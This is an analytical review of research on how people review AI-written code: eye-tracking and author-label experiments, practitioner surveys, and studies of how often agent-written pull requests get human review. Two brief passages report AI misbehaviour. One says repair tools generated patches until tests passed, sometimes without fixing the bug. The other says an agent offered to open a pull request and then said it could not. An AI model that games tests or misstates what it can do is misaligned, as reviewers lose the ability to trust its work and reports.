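The label hardly changed saccade lengths, which averaged between 85 and 110 pixels with or without it. The credible interval allows for a change of at most about 10 per cent. Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent more time on it without reviewing it more thoroughly.

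This conclusion depends too heavily on average saccade length. A reviewer who reads a function twice in the same way doubles her fixation time, but her average saccade length stays the same. Most people would call this more thorough than reading it once. The recordings include some similar behaviour. One developer spent around two minutes on a labelled segment of one file and returned to another labelled segment much later.

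Twenty of the 32 participants said that they applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. The researchers see a gap between what these 20 people intended and what they did, because even they tended to glance at the prompts or the labelled segments. But someone can apply the same criteria and still spend longer on labelled code. The average increase of 30 per cent in fixation time also doesn't show that these 20 people looked longer. The average would be the same if they had spent no extra time on labelled code and the other 12 had spent 80 per cent longer on it.

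The 12 who did change their criteria went in opposite directions. Those with more trust in AI systems expected few logical errors and looked mainly for poor style and inconsistency. Those with less trust focused on the logic. Either group could miss the faults it didn't expect. A reviewer who assumes the logic is sound could spend an extra 15 seconds on variable names without testing that assumption.

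Five participants treated the prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two did both. A reviewer who checks code against the prompt can miss a mistake in the prompt itself, however long she compares the two. Testing against a specification has the same weakness.

### Looking at a fault without seeing it

Khojah and colleagues seeded every file with deliberate faults, including wrong variables and function calls that were still valid Python. They added the faults to make the reviews realistic, and did not measure whether participants found them. They also told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance. The participants' comments and decisions on whether to approve each file could have been used for such an analysis, but the researchers considered it outside the scope of their study. The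 experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time led to better checking.

*Human Attention During Localization* (2025) tracked the eye movements of people looking for bugs in C programs. Participants who failed to find a bug had also fixated on the faulty line, but didn't recognise what was wrong. Successful participants looked at the line for longer or came back to it.

Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation between time spent on buggy code and the number of bugs people found. But noticing a bug could itself cause long fixations, because a reviewer who sees something odd in a line will stay there to work out what it is. Telling people to look longer therefore wouldn't necessarily help them notice bugs.

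The value of a review that finds nothing can be calculated in the same way as the value of a passing test. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that some code is right, and would miss a fault in it 60 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, her belief should rise to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60), or about 0.938. If a label makes her look longer and her chance of missing a fault falls to 40 per cent, her belief should rise to about 0.957. But if she looks longer and still misses 60 per cent of faults, her belief should rise only to 0.938, and she will be overconfident if she takes the extra time as proof of a better review.

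### Earlier experiments

The 2020 experiments used a different kind of machine author: automated program repair tools, which generated fixes for known bugs and which some companies had begun to use. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues showed 37 students real pull requests while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Before each change, the students saw a picture of its supposed author, which was a man, a woman or a machine. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the experiment, so that different participants saw the same code attributed to different authors.

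Participants accepted 78.0 per cent of the changes labelled as written by a machine, 79.7 per cent of those labelled as written by a man and 84.4 per cent of those labelled as written by a woman. Huang and colleagues conclude that people were 4 per cent less likely to accept a machine's work, but they appear to have compared the machine's rate with the average for men and women. The gap between the rates for machine and man is less than two percentage points, which could easily arise by chance with about 570 reviews of each kind.

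Eye-tracking showed no significant effect of the author label on overall fixations or saccades, although only 24 participants had usable recordings. The main brain-imaging result compared reactions to male and female authors, so it doesn't apply to machine-written code. The clearest sign of suspicion came from a questionnaire. People had written all the changes, but participants made 23 comments rating the changes labelled as machine-written worse than those labelled as human-written, and 8 rating them better.

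Bertram and colleagues gave ten students six patches (small fixes) to a large Java charting program. A repair tool had produced two and people had written the other four, but the researchers randomly labelled three as the work of a tool and three as the work of a named person. Participants could look through the whole code base, including its unit tests (short tests of individual parts).

Participants spent about as long on patches labelled as machine-written (348 seconds) as on those labelled as human-written (350 seconds). Acceptance, accuracy and saccade length did not differ significantly either. But participants looked more at the code when the label named a person and more at the tests when it named a tool.

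This result is tentative because the study had only ten students and its reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports a significant overall shift in attention (p < 0.05), but the printed test statistic, F(1,5) = 2.149, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. Either one of the figures is a misprint or the overall shift was not significant. A separate comparison of the time spent on code was significant, according to the paper.

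*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring whether labelling code as machine-written helps people find and repair its faults. The researchers chose prompts that led GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write faulty code. Twenty-eight people, mostly students, had to check and repair this code in three small Java projects. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written it. Eleven of the 14 who weren't told later said they hadn't realised.

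| | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs repaired | 0.577 | 0.446 | 0.042 |
| Fixation time per task (seconds) | 254 | 207 | 0.050 |
| Uses of code-tracing features per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Time reading the instructions (seconds) | 48.6 | 67.4 | 0.029 |

With 12 bugs and 14 people in each group, the success rates work out to 97 of 168 repairs for the informed group and 75 for the other. This is encouraging, and it is the best evidence in any of these studies that a label improves checking, but it is fragile. One or two unusually good programmers in the informed group could account for much of the difference. Tang and colleagues also treat p-values up to 0.10 as partially significant, and several comparisons in a study like this could reach that threshold by chance.

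The informed group seems to have used Copilot nearly twice as often, so Copilot, rather than closer reading, may explain its better repairs. The participants also knew that their job was to check and repair the code, which gave them less reason than an ordinary reviewer to start out believing that it worked. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a label can overcome that belief.

One of the gaze results is hard to interpret. The paper gives the ratio of time spent on code to time spent on comments as 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the other. Participants would then have spent at least four times as long on comments as on code, even though they were repairing the program. The informed group would also have paid relatively more attention to the code, but according to the paper's summary, they paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments. An accidental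 inversion of the ratio would explain both discrepancies.

### Suspicion and reliance on tests

Khojah and colleagues found longer fixations, as did Tang and colleagues, which suggests that people are more wary of code they think an AI system wrote. Huang and colleagues found critical comments but no matching change in gaze, and Bertram and colleagues found that attention moved to the tests while the total time stayed the same. Differences between the tasks could explain much of the variation in these results.

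| Study | Time allowed | Unit tests to read | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 25 seconds per change | no | accept or reject |
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 minutes per patch | yes | accept or reject |
| Tang and colleagues | 20 minutes per project | no, but participants could run the code | repair |
| Khojah and colleagues | 10 minutes per file | no | review and comment |

The students in the scanner had little chance to look longer at anything, because they had at most 25 seconds per change and spent an average of 21.7 on the machine's changes. The changes came with fewer than nine lines of code on average. In the 2026 experiment, people had much more time, but the label still made little difference for short, simple code.

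Khojah and colleagues left out tests in the 2026 study to make participants rely on reading. With tests available, some participants might have used them, and the extra attention might have gone to the tests instead of the code. One engineer with eight years' experience described glancing at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depending on the test cases. A developer with two years' experience took the opposite view, that AI-written code might pass its tests and still be logically wrong.

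All four experiments also had participants check code as their main task. *An Eye for AI* instead tracked the eyes of 35 developers while they wrote programs with an AI assistant. They never looked at about half of the code the assistant suggested, even though they knew where it came from. Knowing that a machine wrote some code doesn't make people examine it if they are busy with something else.

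Gaze data can't show whether the shift towards tests is a sign of trust. A reviewer may study the tests because she is willing to rely on them, or because she suspects they are too weak. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) reports that people put more visual effort into outputs and errors when their help came from Copilot than when it came from a peer. This result could be interpreted in the same two ways. In a survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), practitioners said they gave test inspection more priority for AI-written changes but were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence.

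It would have been sensible to distrust passing tests when reviewing patches from the repair tools of 2020. These tools typically tried one change after another until the available tests passed, so their patches could pass without fixing the underlying problem. If a tool submits only patches that pass, every faulty patch it submits has also passed. A reviewer who was 90 per cent sure of a patch before she saw the results should therefore still be 90 per cent sure afterwards (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.90). To learn more, she would have to read the code or run a test that the tool hadn't used.

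## Experiments on reviewers' verdicts when author labels and code complexity vary

Reviewers' decisions matter more to a project than where they look. In three experiments published in 2026, researchers varied the author's label, the author's seniority or the complexity of the code. Participants accepted or rejected a suggestion in one experiment, rated code and its author in another, and chose between two patches in the third.

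### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

On platforms such as GitHub, a programmer can answer a reviewer's comment with a code revision, which proposes a replacement for the lines under discussion and can be accepted with one click. Suppose the leap-year function checks only whether a year is divisible by 4, and a reviewer comments that it gets 1900 wrong. Someone suggests that the function return yes for years divisible by 4 but not by 100. This revision corrects the answer for 1900 but makes the answer for 2000 wrong. A reviewer still thinking about 1900 could easily accept it.

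Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, had 385 participants review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a suggested revision. Each participant saw only one combination of code complexity (simple or complex) and labelled author of the revision (a person or an AI system). Some revisions were correct and others weren't, so each decision had four possible outcomes.

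| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | appropriate compliance | under-compliance |
| Incorrect revision | over-compliance | appropriate compliance |

Over-compliance was significantly more common in complex code. The author label had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions or on how complexity affected them.

The researchers had expected complexity to increase mental load and uncertainty, so that reviewers would rely more on rules of thumb and on whatever suggestion was in front of them. The result fits that account, but over-compliance can rise for two reasons. Reviewers may become worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones, or they may become more willing to accept revisions of any kind. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates the two by also looking at how often people accept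 correct revisions. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve,

discrimination = z(share of correct revisions accepted) − z(share of incorrect revisions accepted),

and the leaning towards acceptance is half the sum of the same two terms. Some imaginary figures show the difference.

| | Correct revisions accepted | Incorrect revisions accepted | Discrimination | Leaning towards acceptance |
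|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Complex code, reviewers discriminate less well | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Complex code, reviewers are more willing to accept | 94% | 50% | 1.55 | 0.78 |

In both complex cases, over-compliance rises from 30 to 50 per cent. Under-compliance rises from 15 to 30 per cent if reviewers discriminate less well, but falls to 6 per cent if they are only more willing to accept. Reviewers need code that is easier to understand in the first case and a reason to be stricter in the second.

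The lack of a detected label effect is also less conclusive than it sounds. If each participant judged one revision and half of the revisions were incorrect, about 96 people judged an incorrect revision under each label. With groups of that size, the margin of error for the difference between two acceptance rates near 50 per cent is about 14 percentage points, so the label could have changed quite a few decisions without producing a detectable effect.

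### Disclosed AI use and seniority

A rating scale can pick up changes of opinion too small to turn an acceptance into a rejection. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four short pieces of code, which gave 1,788 reviews. One piece contained four seeded bugs, two contained two each, and one contained none.

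Each piece of code had a fictional author, whose title was either Level 1 Engineer (a junior grade) or Principal Engineer. The commit message, a note describing the change, included one sentence on whether the author had used AI to help generate the code. The researchers assigned titles and AI use at random, so differences in the code itself couldn't explain differences in the ratings.

Disclosed AI use changed the author's rated competence by −0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. An earlier study by Gai, Hou and Tu at a large Chinese technology company found a competence penalty for using AI, which Butler and colleagues convert to about −0.28 on their scale. Their interval excludes a penalty of that size. In the Chinese company, the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools themselves, whereas 97.8 per cent of the Microsoft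 participants used AI to generate code. The Microsoft result is therefore weak evidence about workplaces where AI use is unusual.

It also depends on how many participants noticed the sentence about AI, and the researchers didn't ask about this. Some clearly did notice. In optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses about code with disclosed AI use mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 responses about the other code. But if only half of the participants noticed, the effect on those who did would be about twice the average. The lower end of the interval for those participants would then be about −0.26, close to the penalty that the study is supposed to exclude.

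Seniority did affect the ratings, but only slightly. The title of Principal Engineer raised the author's rated competence by 0.178 standard deviations and the rated effectiveness of the code, which combined quality, readability and security, by 0.148. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen competence rating for a senior author would be higher than one for a junior author about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if seniority had no effect. Participants who were more senior themselves did not favour senior authors significantly more than other participants did.

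Some preference for senior authors could be reasonable. Reviewers can't be sure of finding every fault, so an author's record is evidence about the faults they may have missed. If senior engineers write code with fewer security holes, reviewers have grounds to rate a senior engineer's code as slightly more secure. But participants also rated the same code as less readable when its author was labelled junior (p = 0.019). This is better evidence of bias than the security rating, because reviewers can judge readability entirely from the code.

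Butler and colleagues compare their result with an earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior authors had about 62 per cent lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior authors. On a common scale, the gap at Google is about 0.53 standard deviations, about three times the effect of the title in the experiment. They treat this as a rough estimate, since a competence rating differs from pushback on a real change. The rest of the gap could reflect better code, different tasks or ways of treating senior colleagues that a short experiment doesn't reproduce.

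### Ratings, comments and faults found

Participants rated junior authors' code lower, but seniority had no detectable effect on the number of comments. This suggests that the lower ratings came from the author's title rather than from problems participants found by reading more closely, though a comment count doesn't reflect how serious the comments are.

The number of comments is a poor measure of checking for another reason. Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on code with seeded bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. Participants could meet this requirement without finding a bug. One reviewer might leave two comments that identify both bugs, while another might leave six about variable names. The first could still rate the code as good because she thinks both bugs are easy to fix.

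Teams that rely on review to catch faults most need to know whether people miss more of them in a senior author's code. The researchers could test this by comparing how many of the seeded bugs participants reported under each author title. Ratings and comment counts don't measure it.

One review outcome can also change without another changing. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) describes an experiment with 28 developers in which splitting a change into smaller parts reduced the number of issues they wrongly reported, but not the number of real defects they found. A count of all reported issues would have combined the false reports with the real defects.

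Reviewers consider more than correctness when deciding whether to accept code. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports a study in which maintainers of open-source projects reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written patches that the researchers knew to be good. By Singh's definitions, rejecting the other 32 per cent would count as under-compliance, but a maintainer may have good reasons to reject working code, such as inconsistency with the rest of the project.

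The opposite can happen too. The leap-year revision that breaks 2000 is incorrect, but the original code is wrong about three years in every 400 and the revised code about only one. A reviewer might accept it as an improvement and ask for a further fix. She would be over-compliant by Singh's definition, though not necessarily mistaken about the code. (In this case she would probably regret it, since users are more likely to enter 2000 than 1900.)

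### Choosing between two security patches

A label can more easily affect a choice between two similar patches, because even a slight preference can decide it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed participants four real security vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects, each with one patch written by GPT-4o and another by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every patch passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that it fixed the vulnerability without changing what the program otherwise did.

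Participants first chose between two patches without knowing where they came from, and explained their choice. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again. The analysis covered 372 choices by 79 master's students and 14 professionals.

| Supposed author of the patch first chosen | Students who switched | Professionals who switched | All who switched |
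|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 | 2 of 28 | 12 of 186 (6.5%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 | 2 of 28 | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The 6.5 per cent is a useful baseline because some people will change their minds whenever they have the chance. Attributing the chosen patch to a language model raised the figure by about 11 percentage points. The statistical test treats the choices as independent, although each participant made four. That probably matters little here, since 38 different people made the 44 switches.

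There were too few professionals to tell whether experience protects against this bias, though their results seem to suggest it does. With 28 choices under each attribution, the margin of error on the difference between attributions is about 13 percentage points, roughly the size of the difference found among students. The professionals could therefore have been nearly as biased as the students without it showing in the data.

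The design could exaggerate or understate the effect of a label. Revealing a patch's author to people and immediately inviting them to reconsider suggests that they should take authorship into account. But they had already chosen a patch and defended it in writing, which may have made them reluctant to switch. A label seen from the start might have influenced more of them.

This experiment can't show whether distrust of AI leads people to choose worse code, because both patches worked and participants who switched lost no security. If one patch had been faulty, preferring human-labeled code would have helped or harmed them depending on which patch had the human label.

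Their explanations suggest that believing code works can change what people check. Participants learned before making their first choice that both patches passed the tests. Students cited security in 49 per cent of their explanations and professionals in 27 per cent, while professionals cited good coding practices more often (14 per cent against 3). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took the patches' correctness for granted and concentrated on other qualities. They would have been right to do so in this experiment, but if a patch's tests missed a fault, the same habit could lead them to approve it because it was well written.

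### When a label makes no difference

In the experiments by Singh and Butler, average results were similar under AI and human labels. This does not show that reviewers judged the code. Reviewers who accept every revision unread will accept as many with an AI label as with a human one, and so will reviewers who find every fault. To tell these groups apart, researchers need to know how many incorrect revisions people accepted, as well as whether that number changed with the label.

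An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. If an AI label makes 20 per cent of reviewers stricter and another 20 per cent more lenient to the same degree, the average won't change, even though the label has affected 40 per cent of reviewers. Such reactions are plausible because some practitioners in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues trusted AI-written code to be logically sound, while others concentrated on its logic.

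Reviewers may not be interested in the author label. After learning who had supposedly written the security patches, participants didn't comment on authorship in more than 70 per cent of their explanations. Most either repeated their earlier reasons or added new ones about the code. This suggests that many reviewers care more about the patch than about who wrote it, though the label may still have influenced them.

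Practitioners report something quite different about themselves. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1 per cent of 239 respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, for all eight types of change, practitioners were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated checks. For refactoring, or tidying code, 146 of 239 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher.

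Asking people about both kinds of author side by side encourages them to think about the difference, and they may not act on their answers. But the surveys and experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a reviewer can rate two pieces of code equally and still want another test for one of them. Butler's fictional authors were also people who had used AI as a tool, so someone remained responsible for the code. A pull request from a coding agent may not come with a person who understands it and can answer questions.

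These experiments also do not test how AI-written code differs from human-written code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty, which makes the faults harder to find. He adds that people tend to trust automated systems too much and so check less, a habit called automation bias. Automation bias implies more over-compliance under an AI label, which Singh and colleagues did not detect. But plausible-looking faults would mislead reviewers with or without a label.

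### Why reviewers accept wrong revisions of complex code

Singh's result on complexity has at least three possible explanations. Reviewers may be overloaded, they may reasonably decide not to check, or confirmation bias may lead them to read the code as correct because they expect it to be.

*Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* provides independent evidence that overload is a problem. Its premise is that larger and more complex changes increase mental load. In its experiment, 50 software developers reviewed code changes, and reviews of smaller changes were more effective. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, was associated with finding some kinds of defects but not others. Even a reviewer who didn't favour the leap-year revision might, if overloaded, check 1900, 2023 and 2024 correctly, then lose track before she gets to 2000.

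Accepting a revision without checking it can also be sensible if checking costs more than it saves. Suppose one revision in ten is wrong, and each wrong revision costs 200 minutes to put right later. A check of simple code takes 5 minutes and catches 80 per cent of the wrong revisions, so it saves an average of

0.10 × 0.80 × 200 = 16 minutes.

A check of complex code takes 20 minutes but saves only 8, because it catches only 40 per cent of errors. On these figures, a reviewer should check the simple revisions and accept the complex ones, so she will be over-compliant more often with complex code.

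The argument depends on revisions of complex code being as reliable as revisions of simple code. If three in ten revisions of complex code are wrong, the 20-minute check is worth making because it saves 24 minutes on average. It is also worth making if a fault could do much more damage, as in login code. Reviewers also have other options, such as asking for a test or a simpler revision. In an experiment, though, participants don't have to live with the faults they let through, so accepting quickly may be more sensible for them than it would be at work.

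Confirmation bias in McKenzie's sense requires overconfidence, so a reviewer's decision to accept code doesn't establish it. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent sure that a revision is correct before she reads it, and then finds nothing wrong. By the same calculation as for a passing test, her confidence should rise to about 93 per cent if she would miss 30 per cent of faults, as she might in simple code, but only to about 82 per cent if she would miss 90 per cent, as she might in complex code. She might reasonably accept both revisions, but if she is 93 per cent sure of each, she is overconfident about the complex one. Overload could also make her overconfident if she doesn't realise how much she has missed, so researchers would also have to show that her overconfidence came from her initial belief.

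Several additions to Singh's experiment would help separate the explanations. Measuring under-compliance in both simple and complex code would show whether reviewers had become worse at telling correct revisions from incorrect ones or more willing to accept revisions. The researchers could also record reading times, since reviewers who have decided not to check should finish quickly, while overloaded reviewers may spend a long time and still get it wrong. Another addition would be to pay some participants for each incorrect revision they caught. Reviewers who had been accepting revisions to save effort would then check more of them, whereas overloaded reviewers would try harder with less success.

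To isolate confirmation bias, researchers would have to vary what people believe about the code while keeping the code the same. They could tell half of the participants that nine in ten of an author's earlier revisions were correct and the other half that five in ten were, then ask everyone before and after reading how confident they are that the code is correct. The first group would show bias if their confidence rose more than their chance of spotting a fault could justify. Higher final confidence alone wouldn't show bias, because that group started with stronger evidence that the code was correct.

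Another design could build on the security-patch experiment. One group would choose a patch, see that it had failed a new test, and then choose again. A second group would see the same test result before choosing. If the first group kept the failing patch more often than the second group chose it, their earlier choice would have made them discount evidence against it. The researchers would need to assign the failing patch at random, so that both groups judged the same code and not just patches that some participants already preferred.

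## How developers check AI-written changes at work

Developers who check AI-written code at work have often asked for it themselves, want to use it and have other things to do, whereas participants in a review experiment know that checking the code is their job. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) got closer to work conditions by watching seven students and seven professionals program for an hour each. The participants chose their own projects and AI assistants, thought aloud as they worked, and answered questions afterwards.

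### Looking for bias in 2,013 actions

The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as editing a line, running the program or writing a prompt. Of these, 808 involved a language model. The researchers had worked with a cognitive psychologist to cut a list of 239 biases to the 90 that seemed relevant to programming with language models, and to sort these into 15 categories. Two researchers then labelled each action with any categories they saw in it, discussing the labels until they agreed.

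They labelled 456 of the 808 actions that involved a language model as biased (56.4 per cent), compared with 527 of the other 1,205 (43.7 per cent). The paper's abstract gives 56.4 per cent as the share of biased actions that involved a language model, but by the paper's own counts that share is 46.4 per cent. The gap was about as large when they used an older list of ten categories that predates AI assistants, so the new list's tailoring to language models wasn't the only cause.

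The category closest to confirmation bias is "belief confirmation", which means choosing options or interpreting information according to prior beliefs. The researchers saw it in 77 language-model actions by eight participants. Taking a quick solution despite its later drawbacks was about twice as common, with 156 actions.

One developer accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of a charting library because he already had that library in mind and thought it was popular. Another developer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT while debugging. When it later gave the correct answer, he dismissed it, saying it seemed to be "just providing the same thing again".

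The second example is more convincing because the developer misread new evidence to fit what he expected. It also shows that confirmation bias can work against AI-written code. The first example may not be bias, because if a developer knows a suitable library and the assistant independently suggests it, their agreement is some evidence that the library is a good choice.

To call an action biased, an observer needs to know what an unbiased person with the same knowledge would have done. The two researchers could use the participants' spoken thoughts to judge this, but the paper doesn't report how often the researchers agreed before discussing a label.

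The labels were also weak predictors of which actions went wrong. The researchers recorded every action that a participant later undid, redid or discarded. Based on their figures, participants reversed about 30 per cent of the language-model actions labelled as biased and 29 per cent of the others. The rate was 34 per cent for actions labelled as belief confirmation, but the researchers found no significant link between that category and reversals.

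Reversals are a poor measure of confirmation bias, though. A developer who still wrongly believes that some code works has no reason to undo it, so these cases would not show up as reversals in an hour's recording. Developers also reverse changes when they try an idea and discard it, which can be a sensible way to work.

People can accept code without believing it is correct. One student copied styling code from ChatGPT while saying that it might not work, and it broke the page. The student was hasty rather than overconfident, so a warning about overconfidence would not have helped.

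Researchers can find overconfidence only by comparing what people believe about their code with how good it is. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022) made this comparison with 47 people and an early assistant. Participants with access to the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Assistants have changed so much since then that the result is weak evidence about the security of AI-written code today. It is still a clear case of higher confidence accompanying worse code, which researchers can't detect by counting biased actions. The participants were judging code they had just produced with the assistant's help, so the result may not apply to people reviewing somebody else's pull request.

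### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers tend to describe themselves as wary of AI-written code. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 239 practitioners answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI systems. Most had experience of both, and 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-written ones. At the outset, 64.9 per cent trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, 24.3 per cent trusted both equally and 10.9 per cent trusted the AI-written ones more.

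| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the outset | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves but records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
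| Works through difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Asks for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |

The respondents used tests more for AI-written changes but relied on them less as a reason to approve. These findings are compatible, because a test can help a reviewer find a problem without convincing her that there are no others. Relying less on tests is also sensible when the reviewer doesn't know who wrote them or how carefully.

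Relying on one's own reasoning is harder to assess. The reviewer may think of a case that the author and the tests both missed. But she has to choose the cases, work out the right answers and decide when to stop, and a prior belief can influence her at each step. If a leap-year function is wrong only for years such as 2000, a reviewer who checks 2023, 2024 and 1900 may think she has covered every critical case.

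The respondents also said they held AI-written changes to a higher standard, but they didn't report using more kinds of checks. To verify difficult logic, they used an average of 2.9 methods for AI-written changes and 3.0 for human-written ones. They may apply each method more thoroughly to AI-written changes, but the survey didn't measure how long they spent or how many faults they found.

Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. On average, understanding the author's intent from the description ranked first for human-written changes but fourth for AI-written ones, while running the code rose from seventh to fifth. If these rankings reflect how they work, respondents rely less on the description when reviewing AI-written changes and gather more evidence of their own, though they still spend more time on each of four kinds of reading and reasoning than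 on running the code.

### Changes that pass their tests

Many projects use continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the program and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked practitioners to assume these checks had passed and say how likely they were to accept each of eight types of change without further explanation. The respondents appear to be the same 239 people who answered the other survey, so the two surveys aren't independent evidence.

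| Type of change | Would probably accept if human-written | Would probably accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
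| Login and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The type of change mattered far more to respondents than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Nearly three-quarters would probably accept an AI-written cleanup based on passing tests, but fewer than one in ten would accept security-sensitive code written by a person on that basis. This is reasonable because tests reveal little about attacks that nobody thought to simulate, and a mistake in a login check can do serious harm.

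Who wrote a change mattered most when the change was a refactoring. Refactoring is meant to leave the code's behaviour unchanged, but passing tests are evidence of this only for the behaviour they cover. A reviewer may be willing to trust a colleague that the untested behaviour is also unchanged.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second and referred specifically to further explanation from a human, which encouraged a different answer. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper limits.

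### How often anybody reviews the change

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset covering GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4 per cent. AI systems alone had reviewed another 22.7 per cent, and the remaining 15.9 per cent had some recorded human participation.

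In repositories where Duma and colleagues had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people had taken part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1 per cent and 30.8 per cent respectively. In the remaining repositories, the share for agent-written pull requests was only about 10 per cent. The low overall figure is therefore largely due to which projects the agents' changes went to. The researchers also counted any pull request with no comments as unreviewed, so their figures leave out people who read a change and approved it without comment.

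*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different result with an extended version of the same dataset by dividing the pull requests according to whose account submitted them.

| Merged pull requests | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|
| Submitted from an AI agent's own account | 1.7% |
| Submitted by a person working with an agent | 79.0% |
| Written by a person without an agent | 19.8% |

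The counting method may explain part of the difference between the first two rows. If an agent submits a change from its own account, comments from the developer who requested it count as coming from someone other than the author. If she submits the agent's work from her own account, she counts as the author, and the figures leave out her own check. Gao and colleagues also suggest that people may use agents mainly for easy tasks, which need less review.

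Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with another collection of GitHub records in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Whether agent-written changes got more or less independent review than human-written ones depended on whether they counted the developer who had used the agent as a reviewer or as the author. When studying confirmation bias, it makes more sense to treat this developer as an author. She chose the task, wrote the prompt and probably hopes that the result works, so her check lacks the fresh view of a second person. In 40.1 per cent of the agent-written pull requests, the developer who had used the agent was the only person to examine the changes.

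According to Agarwal and colleagues, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14 per cent found for human-written ones. The AIDev pull requests date from roughly the first half of 2025, so Duma and Gao's figures may describe an early period of carelessness that has largely passed.

These records don't contradict what practitioners told Rahman and colleagues. The researchers asked how people review a change, whereas the records mostly show whether anyone reviewed it. Even a strict reviewer can't block a change that its author merges without requesting a review. The researchers also recruited partly from developers who had left review comments, so their survey probably underrepresented people who merge agents' work without reading it.

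### What reviewers discuss

Human reviewers ask fewer questions about code written by AI agents than about code written by people. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a language model to classify 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of code, from 300 projects. Human reviewers who opened a conversation began with a question about the context or reasoning in 31 per cent of cases for human-written code and 17 per cent for agent-written code. Reviewers of agent-written code were more likely to propose a change without asking anything or pointing out a weakness (33 per cent against 12).

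This fits the survey, in which fewer respondents said they would ask for clarification of AI-written logic. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something, or the answer may already be in the description. More worryingly, they may take the purpose of the change for granted. A question such as "Why are we removing this check?" can reveal that well-written code does the wrong thing.

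Review conversations about agent-written code were 11.8 per cent longer than those about human-written code. Since the latter averaged 1.76 comments, the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations, and agents wrote some of those comments. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, then said it couldn't when the reviewer asked for it. That part of the conversation did nothing to check the code.

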